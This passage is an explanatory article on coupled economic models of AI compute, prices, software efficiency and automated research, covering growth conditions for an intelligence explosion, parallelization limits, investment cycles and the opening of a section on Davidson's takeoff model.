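# Joint models of compute, cost and AI productivity, and combining forecasts from different kinds of model

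## What compute, cost and AI productivity are, and what it means to model them together

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on how much computing power developers use, what they pay for it, how well their software turns that computing power into capability, and how fast researchers improve the software. These quantities affect one another because AI systems earn revenue that pays for more hardware and do a growing part of the research that produces their successors. A coupled model is a set of equations in which how each variable changes depends on the others, so a forecaster has to solve the equations together. Most of the tools for building one come from growth economics.

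### The quantities

Compute (C) is the computing power available to train, run and experiment on AI systems. Forecasters count it either in operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), or in numbers of a standard chip. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Growth estimates depend on the unit. *AI scaling*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, includes a November 2026 estimate that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

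The price of compute is what a buyer pays per operation, though the literature usually reports the inverse, operations per dollar, which is called price performance. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Lennart Heim suggests using the hourly rate for a rented cloud machine as a proxy, since it includes energy and the owner's markup. Total spending can rise even as the price falls. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, spending on compute for machine learning grew much faster over a decade than hardware improved.

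Software efficiency (S) is how much capability a unit of compute yields, relative to a base year. Researchers measure it by how much less compute a new system needs to match an old one. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10x growth a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Many papers call this growth "algorithmic progress", but the essay attributes much of it to better training data.

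Effective compute is the product of physical compute, C, and software efficiency, S, and many models use it as their single measure of capability. The price of compute determines how much C a budget buys. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. Over that period, price performance doubled about every two years, a 4x gain, and the compute needed for that accuracy halved every nine months, a gain of about 40x. Together these imply a 160-fold fall in cost, close to the actual fall.

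Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. If a tax preparer takes four hours to complete a return without AI and two hours with it, the uplift is 2x. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to separate uplift in speed from uplift in value, where value means what a worker's team or leadership would care about. For example, writing a report in half the time is an uplift in speed, but not in value if nobody wanted the report.

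The automation fraction (f) is the share of tasks in a kind of work that AI can do without people. If washing and drying take three quarters of the time a household spends on laundry, and sorting and folding take the rest, a machine that washes and dries gives f = 0.75. If the machine needs no human time, the laundry takes a quarter of the hours it used to, an uplift of 4x. A faster machine would not increase the uplift, because somebody still has to sort and fold. The general formula, Amdahl's law, is uplift = 1/(1 − f). It gives 2x at f = 0.5, 10x at 0.9 and 100x at 0.99, so automating the last few tasks raises uplift far more than automating the first few.

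### The loop, and forecasts that leave it open

Money buys chips and the power to run them. Developers divide the resulting compute between training new systems, running experiments and serving customers. Training raises capability directly, while experiments raise it through S, because researchers learn which changes to algorithms and data work, and the next system gets more out of each operation. A more capable system then leads to more compute and a higher S. Customers pay more for it, and that revenue, or the expectation of it, finances more chips. Researchers who use it also work faster, so S rises sooner.

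A forecaster has to decide how much of this loop to include in the model. An exogenous variable follows a fixed schedule set outside the model, while the model's own equations determine an endogenous variable. If every variable is exogenous, the forecast multiplies separate trends. In an invented example, compute and software efficiency each triple every year, so effective compute rises 27 × 27 = 729-fold in three years. If the starting trends are the same but AI speeds up software progress to 1.5 times its original pace in the second year and double the original pace in the third, software efficiency rises about 140-fold instead of 27-fold, and effective compute rises about 3,800-fold.

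The best-known forecast of the multiplying kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a working draft by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. One input was the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 software. Cotra derived it from six comparisons with nature, including the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the computation of all of evolution. The comparisons Cotra weighted most heavily started from the brain's processing speed. Their medians ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long the model must work before it gets useful feedback.

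On the other side stood what a developer could afford in each future year. Here Cotra projected three curves:

- the price of compute, halving every 2.5 years
- spending on the largest training run, reaching $1 billion in 2025 and then doubling every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy
- the compute needed for a fixed result, halving every two to three years as algorithms improve

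Each curve eventually levels off, and the forecast multiplies them together. The median date was 2052. No curve in the calculation affects another, so faster software progress than Cotra assumed would not have changed projected spending, and greater AI capability would not have sped up research.

Scott Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's data. The forecast implied that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Over five years, that meant growth of 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold. Most of the gap came from software efficiency, which roughly tripled each year. Cotra had assumed an annual improvement of about 30%, based mainly on one study of image classifiers. The report's error is weak evidence for coupled models, because it came from a wrong input at a time when, in Alexander's judgment,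 AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. The argument for coupling applies to later years, when AI does enough of the research for the feedback to matter.

Later models included parts of the feedback loop. Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model let AI take over research tasks, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Epoch AI's GATE added investment and the wider economy.

### Production functions

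To let one quantity affect another, a modeler needs a rule for how inputs combine. Economists call such a rule a production function: it takes amounts of inputs and returns an amount of output. With research labor L and compute C as inputs, the simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas form,

Y = L^w · C^(1−w),

where Y is research output and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labor. The constant-elasticity form, or CES, is more general:

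Y = [w · L^ρ + (1−w) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1, the second formula becomes the first. Kwa (2026), in a METR note on researcher productivity, illustrates the extremes with left and right shoes, which are useless without each other, and butter and margarine, which can replace each other in most uses. The table shows what happens as compute grows and labor stays fixed, when both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights.

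| σ | Output when compute grows 10x | Output when compute grows 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (left and right shoes) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
| unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500 |

When σ is below 1, the scarce input becomes a bottleneck. At σ = 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however much compute is added. When σ is 1, output has no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in compute raises it only 3.2-fold. When σ is above 1, the abundant input can largely substitute for the scarce one.

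A modest change in compute also gives little evidence about which row is right. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a central value of ρ = −0.15 for labor and compute, or σ of about 0.87. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in compute then yields 2.9, compared with 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas, a difference that few real datasets could detect. A thousandfold increase yields 13, compared with 32 under Cobb-Douglas, and only the Cobb-Douglas output can keep growing past a ceiling near 100. Modelers who agree about the present can therefore disagree widely about a future with vastly more compute.

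Kwa's note applies the same formulas to uplift. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, Cobb-Douglas gives a researcher uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. The result hardly depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between code and everything else a researcher produces, because researchers shift their hours. At σ = 0.5, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding became 23 times faster per hour and shrank to 17% of working time, for an uplift of 2.75x. At σ = 2, it implies that coding became only 4.8 times faster and grew to 83% of working time, for an uplift of 2.9x. σ cannot be 0, because code output could then have at most doubled.

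The count of lines of code is the weak point of this estimate. If AI-written code is nearly twice as wordy for the same function, as Kwa thinks possible, the estimated uplift falls to about 2x. Faster researchers also don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because research needs compute as well as labor. If research speed scales with labor speed to the power of 0.55, a figure Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, researchers who work 2.8x faster make research as a whole about 1.8x faster.

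The elasticity also governs the spending side of the loop. When AI gets cheaper, buyers may spend less on it or buy so much more that their total bill rises. Epoch AI argued in a 2025 essay, *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, that the outcome depends on σ between AI and other goods. If σ is above 1, cheaper AI takes a larger share of the economy. The history of computers fits both cases. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, consistent with σ above 1, and then declined as a share of GDP. For AI, the essay points out that investment soared while software efficiency improved. That rules out a simple story in which efficiency gains reduce spending, but investors may have been responding to rising capability and might have spent as much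 without those gains.

### The research equation

The part of the loop that runs through research has its own standard equation, adapted from a model of ideas that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Up to a constant,

dS/dt = L^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β).

The left side is how fast software efficiency is rising at a given moment. L is research labor, and α measures how much adding labor helps. With α = 0.25, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 19%, since people duplicate work and wait for one another. C is compute, which researchers need for experiments, and ζ measures how much adding compute helps.

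The last term describes how past progress affects further progress. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate of software efficiency, L^α · C^ζ · S^(−β). If β, the difficulty exponent, were zero, a fixed research effort would deliver the same percentage gain every year. When β is above zero, improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.5, once software has become 100 times more efficient, the same labor and compute produce growth at a tenth of the original rate. Whether AI's contribution can more than offset this slowdown depends on the exponents.

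METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, adds AI through the labor term. It replaces L with L/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of tasks automated, because people concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot yet do. The fraction f follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, and on Kwa's assumptions, moving from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Better software raises f, which multiplies human labor further and so speeds up software progress. With α = 0.25, automating half of the tasks doubles effective labor but speeds up software progress by only 19%, and automating 99% of them multiplies effective labor by 100 but speeds up progress only about threefold. (Greenblatt's larger exponent of 0.55 applies to making each researcher faster, which helps more than adding the equivalent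 in researchers working in parallel.) Human labor and compute remain exogenous in Kwa's model, so it leaves out any feedback from AI progress to the money spent on them.

Other models leave out labor. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) keeps only experiment compute as an input, on the grounds that compute is plausibly the main bottleneck and that the assumption simplifies the mathematics. Without labor as an input, the model cannot represent automated researchers speeding up progress.

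### Where the numbers come from, and how they can be wrong

A modeler can choose values for α, ζ and β by calibration or estimation. Calibration means setting them by judgment, borrowing from other studies or matching a few known facts. Kwa calibrated his values and calls them "basically educated guesses." For example, he puts β between 0.3 and 1, and f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026. Estimation means inferring the parameters statistically from data, which works only if they are identifiable, meaning that different values would produce different observations. If labor and compute had always grown at the same rate, no amount of data on software progress could separate α from ζ.

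Estimated numbers are not automatically better than calibrated ones. Epoch AI surveyed published estimates of software progress and found that their intervals stretch from 1.1x to 300x a year, mostly because few systems have both a known training compute and a comparable test score. Assumptions in the statistical model can also distort an estimate. One paper assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill argued that this could have inflated its estimate of the growth rate as much as ninefold.

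Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values in a given set of equations. Modelers usually handle it by giving each parameter a range, drawing values at random, running the model many times and reporting the spread of results. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized Cotra's forecast as overconfident because it used single numbers for the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median estimate made in early 2026.

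Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the equations are right, and random draws do not capture it. Effective compute treats S as one multiplier that applies equally to small and large training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. These runs were tiny by current standards, and the pattern may not hold at the frontier. If it does, part of what looks like research progress comes from scale, and no value of S in the formula C × S would correct this. The random draws also involve a structural choice, because Kwa draws each parameter independently. In a review of forecasts of advanced AI, Epoch AI objected to a similar step in a model of whole brain emulation, which treated brain scanning and neuroscience as independent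 although progress in one would probably speed up the other.

Forecasting models that share a basic structure form a model family. Trend curves fitted to test scores are one family and economic growth models are another. Epoch AI's review distinguishes more broadly between models built from detailed inputs, such as compute and algorithms, and models built from historical base rates. Different families can give very different forecasts. Cotra's median was 2052, while a base-rate model by Davidson, separate from his later takeoff model, put its median beyond 2100. Agreement within a family is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models can share mistakes. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added a feedback that Cotra's report lacked, but both models put software progress far too low. Using Epoch AI's newer figures moves the Full Takeoff Model's date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

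## What the equations imply before any data are used

The smallest useful coupled model covers only the financial side of the loop, from revenue to compute and back. It rests on four assumptions.

- Compute grows by what spending buys, less depreciation: dC/dt = X/P − δC. X is spending per year, P is the price of a unit of compute, and δ is the share of hardware that developers retire each year.
- P falls at a constant rate h.
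- Revenue is proportional to (C·S)^ε, which is effective compute to the power ε. If ε = 0.5, four times the effective compute earns twice the revenue.
- X is a fixed share of revenue.

Growth rates in this section are continuous, so a quantity that grows at rate g multiplies by e^g in a year. Dividing the first equation by C gives the growth rate of compute, g_C = X/(P·C) − δ. It stays constant only if the amount of hardware that spending buys, X/P, grows as fast as C itself. Spending grows as fast as revenue, at ε(g_C + g_S), where g_S is the growth rate of software efficiency, and the falling price adds h. Steady growth therefore requires

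g_C = ε(g_C + g_S) + h,

and for ε below 1 the solution is

g_C = (ε·g_S + h)/(1 − ε).

Depreciation drops out. It determines how much hardware a given budget can sustain, but not how fast the stock grows in the long run.

If ε = 0.5, g_S = 1.1 and h = 0.3, software efficiency triples every year and the price of compute falls by 26% a year. The formula then gives g_C = 1.7, or about 5.5x a year, and revenue grows about 4x a year. A forecaster who treated spending as exogenous and assumed it grew at the same rate would also get 1.7, but the two forecasts respond differently when an input changes. If h rises from 0.3 to 0.4, g_C rises by 0.1 in the exogenous forecast and by 0.2 in the coupled model. The coupled model gives a larger increase because each addition to compute growth raises revenue growth, and therefore spending growth, by half as much, so the total is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ...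 = 0.2. An increase of 0.1 in g_S raises g_C by 0.1 in the coupled model but does not change the exogenous forecast.

The multiplier is 1/(1 − ε), so the result depends heavily on ε. With the other values unchanged, compute grows 3.4x a year at ε = 0.4, 11x at 0.6 and 365x at 0.8. At ε = 1, the growth rate rises exponentially. Above 1, compute in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, find a similar threshold for reinvested capital in general, which diverges only if returns rise more than proportionally with capital and the starting stock exceeds a critical size.

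Even the moderate case cannot last. Growing 4x a year, industry revenue of $100 billion would reach $100 trillion within five years, which is close to the output of the world economy. Either ε or the share of revenue that developers spend on compute has to change before then.

### Automated research with fixed compute

The other half of the loop runs through research. Suppose that AI does all of the research and that compute stays fixed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how the research equation then closes on itself. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C·S. Putting this into dS/dt = L^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β) and treating C as a constant gives

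dS/dt ∝ S^(1+α−β).

A higher S now adds researchers but also leaves harder problems. If α and β are equal, the two effects cancel and S grows exponentially. If α is larger, the growth rate keeps rising, and if β is larger, it keeps falling. In the table, all three cases start from S = 1 and growth of 5x a year.

| α − β | S after 3 months | after 1 year | after 2 years | after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
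| 0.2 | 1.52 | 7.0 | 174 | about 20 million |
| 0 | 1.50 | 5.0 | 25 | 125 |
| −0.2 | 1.47 | 4.0 | 12 | 29 |

The cases are within about 3% of one another after three months, a difference far smaller than the error in any published measure of software efficiency, but after three years they differ by a factor of several hundred thousand. In the first case, S grows without bound as time approaches about 3.1 years, which is called a finite-time singularity. The time until the singularity is 1 divided by the product of α − β and the initial growth rate, so halving α − β to 0.1 delays it to 6.2 years.

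Jafari and colleagues show that this result holds more generally. A capability I diverges in finite time whenever its rate of improvement is at least a·I^p, with a positive and p above 1, and they give a latest possible date. With a = 1.61 and p = 1.2, the values in the first row, that date is again 3.1 years from the start. If the rate is at most a·I^p, with p no greater than 1 and a bounded, the capability cannot diverge in finite time.

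Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in efficiency, or in labor, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. This makes the model something of a lower bound, since a developer could also use the AI researchers to make their successors smarter.

### Why no real quantity follows the curve to the end

Three years into the first case, software efficiency would double in five days, and infinitely many further doublings would have to fit into the following 39 days. Physical limits would prevent this, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy and a data center has only so much power, cooling and memory bandwidth. Jafari and colleagues translate such limits into ceilings on the rate of improvement. If dS/dt has a fixed ceiling, S can grow at most linearly. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects efficiency to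 become infinite. The models' defenders claim only that the curve may fit better than an exponential over a wide range of capability, until factors outside the model become dominant.

The equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back immediately, whereas developers build systems one after another. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If this time never falls below some minimum, S cannot diverge, because only a finite number of finite improvements can happen before any given date. Suppose gains in the first case take effect only every six months, starting from the same 5x a year. S still grows faster than any exponential, but it reaches about 770 after three years, instead of 20 million, and about 33,000 after four years, when the continuous version has already diverged.

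A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. Ord proves that this condition, together with improvements that add up to infinity, is necessary and sufficient. Larger improvements cannot make up for slow generations. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, capability never diverges, even if each generation multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, adding 1/n to capability each time is enough. Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 in which AI researchers run on the chips they are improving. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Actual training runs and chip factories have a minimum duration, so Ord considers the default to be growth that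 is faster than exponential but never diverges.

A forecaster can therefore use the date of a singularity only as a sign of when the model must fail. How much S grows before then depends on the length of the development cycle, which the standard research equation leaves out.

### When labor and compute are poor substitutes

The condition α > β assumes that α stays constant however many AI researchers share the same chips. Suppose instead that labor and experiment compute combine through the CES function, with equal weights at the start, to produce output Y, and that progress follows dS/dt = Y · S^(1−β). Growth accelerates as long as a 1% increase in labor raises Y by more than β percent. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), that increase always raises Y by 0.5%, so with β = 0.3 growth accelerates indefinitely.

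When σ is below 1, labor's contribution shrinks as labor becomes abundant. It starts at 0.5% here too, so growth accelerates at first. Growth slows once the contribution falls below 0.3%, because the researchers are waiting for experiments. This happens after AI labor has grown 2.3-fold if σ = 0.5, or about 280-fold if σ = 0.87, the AI Futures Project's central value. With compute fixed, any σ below 1 therefore makes the acceleration temporary rather than unending, and a modest difference in σ greatly changes how much AI labor grows before the acceleration stops.

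Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call such an episode a growth spurt in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and show that it can arise within software too. If a system's compute bill has two equal parts and AI can improve the algorithms behind only one of them, even infinite progress on that part only halves the bill. A spurt also ends if the algorithms that AI improves are near a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two.

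AI might escape a human bottleneck by learning to do more kinds of work. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of progress that S combines. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the automation fraction f. A model that counts only efficiency implies that enough first-year computer science students could match the best AI researcher in the world, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

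In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, with σ below 1. People can do all of them and AI can do a fraction f. If AI labor on the automated tasks were free and unlimited, human researchers could still produce only

L · (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, and f = 0.9 gives a tenfold gain. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the same f multiplies research about 370-fold, because plentiful output on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce output on the others.

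Suppose that each 1% gain in S shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. In the notation used here, growth then accelerates without end only if two conditions hold:

α > β and α·μ > (1 − σ)·β.

The first is the old condition, α > β. The second says that AI must take over the remaining tasks fast enough to keep raising the ceiling. If every tenfold gain in S halves the human-only share, μ is 0.30. At σ = 0.61 the second condition is then harder to meet than the first, because it requires α to be at least 1.3 times β. At σ = 0.8 the second is easier to meet, so α > β is enough to satisfy both.

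Exceeding one threshold by a wide margin does not make up for missing the other. More efficient AI is eventually limited by how fast people finish the tasks it cannot do, while AI that can do more tasks spreads the same compute over more of them. In the model, growth can also accelerate forever without research becoming fully automated, because f approaches 1 but never reaches it. This depends on μ staying constant. If a few tasks remain permanently beyond AI, f levels off, the ceiling stops rising and the acceleration ends.

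In Tadepalli's model, compute is used only to run AI researchers, not experiments. The shortage of experiment compute described above could therefore stop an acceleration even if both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

### Combining the research loop and the economic loop

Fixed compute is a useful simplification for a rapid burst of software progress, but over several years revenue buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues offer a simple rule for adding up the loops. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. With effective compute as the measure of capability, and all research automated, their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration becomes

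α/β + ε + ε·ζ/β > 1.

The first term is the research loop from the previous examples. In the second term, better AI earns revenue that buys compute, and this raises effective compute directly. In the third, that revenue buys compute for experiments, and those experiments raise S.

With invented values of α = 0.4, ζ = 0.4, β = 1 and ε = 0.5, the terms are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. None of them reaches 1, but their sum is 1.1. An analyst who studied only the research loop or only spending would wrongly conclude that growth must slow. The price trend h does not appear in the condition, so cheaper chips speed up growth in the minimal model without affecting whether it accelerates.

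Revenue here can be the income of a single AI company, so the economic terms can contribute before AI transforms the economy, provided that AI improves at work customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimize algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. If narrow capabilities improve much faster than broad ones, software efficiency could accelerate while revenue hardly responds, and the economic terms would contribute little.

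Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the analysis to a network of research sectors. Research and automation in one sector raise research productivity in others (a technological loop), and higher output finances more research in every sector (an economic loop). Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, when the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

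A gain can travel through a network by many routes, so a sum of separate terms is not enough to tell whether growth explodes. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition using a table of numbers with a row and a column for each quantity that accumulates. Each entry gives the percentage by which the growth of one quantity speeds up when another, or the same one, rises by 1%. The table's largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network passes on a gain, and growth explodes if it exceeds 1. In a hypothetical case with two sectors, a 1% advance in either speeds up progress by 0.7% in the same sector and by 0.4% in the other. The largest eigenvalue is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the sectors accelerate together, although each would slow down alone.

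Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and research in other sectors only 5% automated, the model reached a singularity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as the automation of tasks advanced fast enough, a requirement close to Tadepalli's second condition. The simulation takes the full automation of software research as given, so the six years are not a forecast from today. No real economy could reach a singularity either. The simulation shows that small amounts of automation outside software can matter a great deal when the sectors support one another.

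### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the threshold in the way an epidemiologist would. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Similarly, an improvement in AI amplifies itself if it leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Burtsev's reproduction number is

R = χ·a/H.

Here a measures how strongly better AI raises research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system. H measures how quickly further progress gets harder. (Burtsev writes H as σ, but this σ is unrelated to substitution.) With full automation, fixed compute and no losses (χ = 1), a is α and H is β, so R = α/β and R > 1 is the familiar condition.

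The factor χ accounts for a bottleneck that the other conditions leave out. A laboratory whose AI generates many good ideas may still have R below 1 if its staff cannot test and adopt most of them. Having many people involved does not rule out a high χ if they review and integrate the work efficiently.

Burtsev also includes a delay τ between an improvement and its effect on later research. Extra compute or staff speeds up each round of research, but the rate of amplification cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, however much a developer adds. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small lead can double no faster than about every ten months. When R is just above 1, amplification is so slow at first that an observer could mistake it for ordinary progress. Fast progress does not prove that R exceeds 1, since it may come from a large research budget.

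R need not stay above 1. Burtsev assumes that any given research approach has a capability limit and that H rises without bound near it, so R eventually falls toward zero. In an example, Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway between today's capability and that limit, and superintelligence at 80% of the distance. Without any feedback, AGI takes 24 years, which Burtsev chose to resemble expert surveys, and superintelligence takes 96 years.

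| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the second row, R never reaches 1, yet feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the third, R rises only slightly above 1 and falls back before AGI. These dates therefore depend less on whether R passes 1 than on the overall strength of the feedback, which affects the date of superintelligence far more than the date of AGI. Nobody has measured a, so Burtsev chose values that produce different kinds of behavior.

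The same mathematics applies to several laboratories that learn from one another. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three developers each have an R below 1 but share improvements freely, which brings the group's R above 1. They take 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for closed laboratories, despite putting 20% less effort into research. If real laboratories learn from one another in this way, a forecaster who measured only the feedback inside each company would miss part of it.

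### Limits on parallel work

All of these models let any number of AI researchers contribute at the same time. When the exponent α is below 1, each additional researcher adds less than the one before but still adds something, so enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell (2026) disputes this conclusion in an Epoch AI report, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He imagines a team of engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join, they could not double productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to identify changes, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

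AI research has similar constraints. Many steps in a training run depend on earlier steps, so extra chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any one of them. Researchers must also avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine those results. Trammell therefore adds a variable for the technology of dividing and recombining work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities, the supply of researchers and the number that this technology can keep productively busy.

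The outcome depends on how fast the technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of researchers, the earlier conditions still hold. If it improves more slowly, growth may still explode, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate.

In a simple version, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows as S^q, with q below 1. This number replaces the supply of researchers as the limit, and the exponent on S in the research equation falls from 1 + α − β to 1 + αq − β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the values for the diverging case in the earlier table, q = 0.8 delays the singularity from 3.1 years to 6.2. At q = 0.6 growth is exponential, and at lower values of q the growth rate falls over time.

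Trammell's argument weakens the common inference that if software efficiency has historically grown faster than research inputs, then α exceeds β and automation would lead to an explosion. The historical record comes from a period when researchers were scarce, so it contains little evidence about a time when they are abundant and coordination is scarce. The inference still works in the other direction. If software efficiency has grown more slowly than research inputs, Trammell's model with fixed inputs cannot produce an explosion either.

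The ceiling might be high. AI agents can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs instantly, so replacing human teams with them could bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. Automated research could also speed up without adding researchers, for example if each AI researcher gets better at choosing which experiments to run. Trammell says the key parameter has barely been studied, and suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

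### Investment cycles

Every outcome so far has been some form of growth. The minimal spending model cannot produce a downturn, because spending follows current revenue and the growth rate moves smoothly toward its steady value. Coupled equations can also produce booms and busts if investment, supply and demand respond to one another with a lag. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, study a model with supply x, unmet demand y and investment z:

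dx/dt = b·z − m·x

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/u) − k·x·y

dz/dt = k·x·y − n·z

Investment adds to supply, which otherwise decays. Demand recovers toward the size of the market, u, and falls as supply meets it. Sales, k·x·y, attract new investment, and investment also decays. The last two equations resemble ecologists' equations for predators and prey, with demand as the prey.

The behavior depends on k, which measures both how readily supply meets demand and how strongly sales draw in investment. With the values Roman and Bertolotti chose, the market never develops if k is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and 0.005, it settles at a steady level. Above 0.005, it cycles forever without any outside shock. In each cycle, high sales attract investment, but the new supply arrives after demand has fallen. Investment then dries up, and demand recovers while supply shrinks.

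They then link ten technologies in a network, so that growth in one enlarges the markets for related ones. If this spillover is strong enough, booms and busts become irregular, and two runs of the model that begin almost identically soon diverge. Successive booms and busts tend to get larger until demand collapses to zero, even though the potential market keeps growing throughout. A forecast could therefore be right about AI's long-run potential but badly wrong about investment in any particular year.

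The model shows that such cycles are possible, but it is weak evidence that AI will have one. Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameters to illustrate types of behavior, and their empirical support is a visual resemblance to trading in non-fungible tokens, a speculative digital asset. The equations contain no chip prices, research or software efficiency. They do identify the possibility that spending on AI could fall sharply even while the technology continues to improve, which a steady-growth model rules out by construction.

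### What theory alone cannot settle

These conditions alone do not determine whether growth will accelerate, because each depends on parameters whose values theory does not supply. The available estimates of α, β and σ are too imprecise to settle the question. When Tadepalli drew parameter values at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Some links have no data from which to make an estimate. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute laboratories use to run AI researchers.

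Jafari and colleagues propose avoiding separate estimates by checking whether the speed of improvement rises more than proportionally with capability. This requires measuring changes in a rate of change, which magnifies any noise in the data. The result also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If a capability index rises by a fixed number of points each time S grows tenfold, exponential growth in S looks like a straight line. If that index starts at zero, the diverging case in the first table would fail the test for almost two years, until S had risen about 150-fold. Ord notes that nobody has settled which measure of intelligence such equations should use.

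The equations also assume that their exponents stay constant. An equation that fits today's data may stop applying when human tasks run out, experiments become the bottleneck or AI teams grow too large to coordinate. Each of these would change the exponents at levels of automation that no laboratory has yet reached, so several sets of equations can fit the existing data but predict different outcomes at those levels.

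## Simulations of the whole economy

The growth conditions determine whether progress accelerates, but forecasters also want dates and amounts of money. To get them, a modeler has to give every parameter a value, start from the current economy and calculate forward in small steps. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both do this for the world economy. In both models, AI raises output, and part of that output pays for more AI.

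### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to study how suddenly AI could go from useful to transformative. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from automating a task and could make the necessary changes within a year. The model therefore estimates when AI could automate tasks, and actual adoption may come later.

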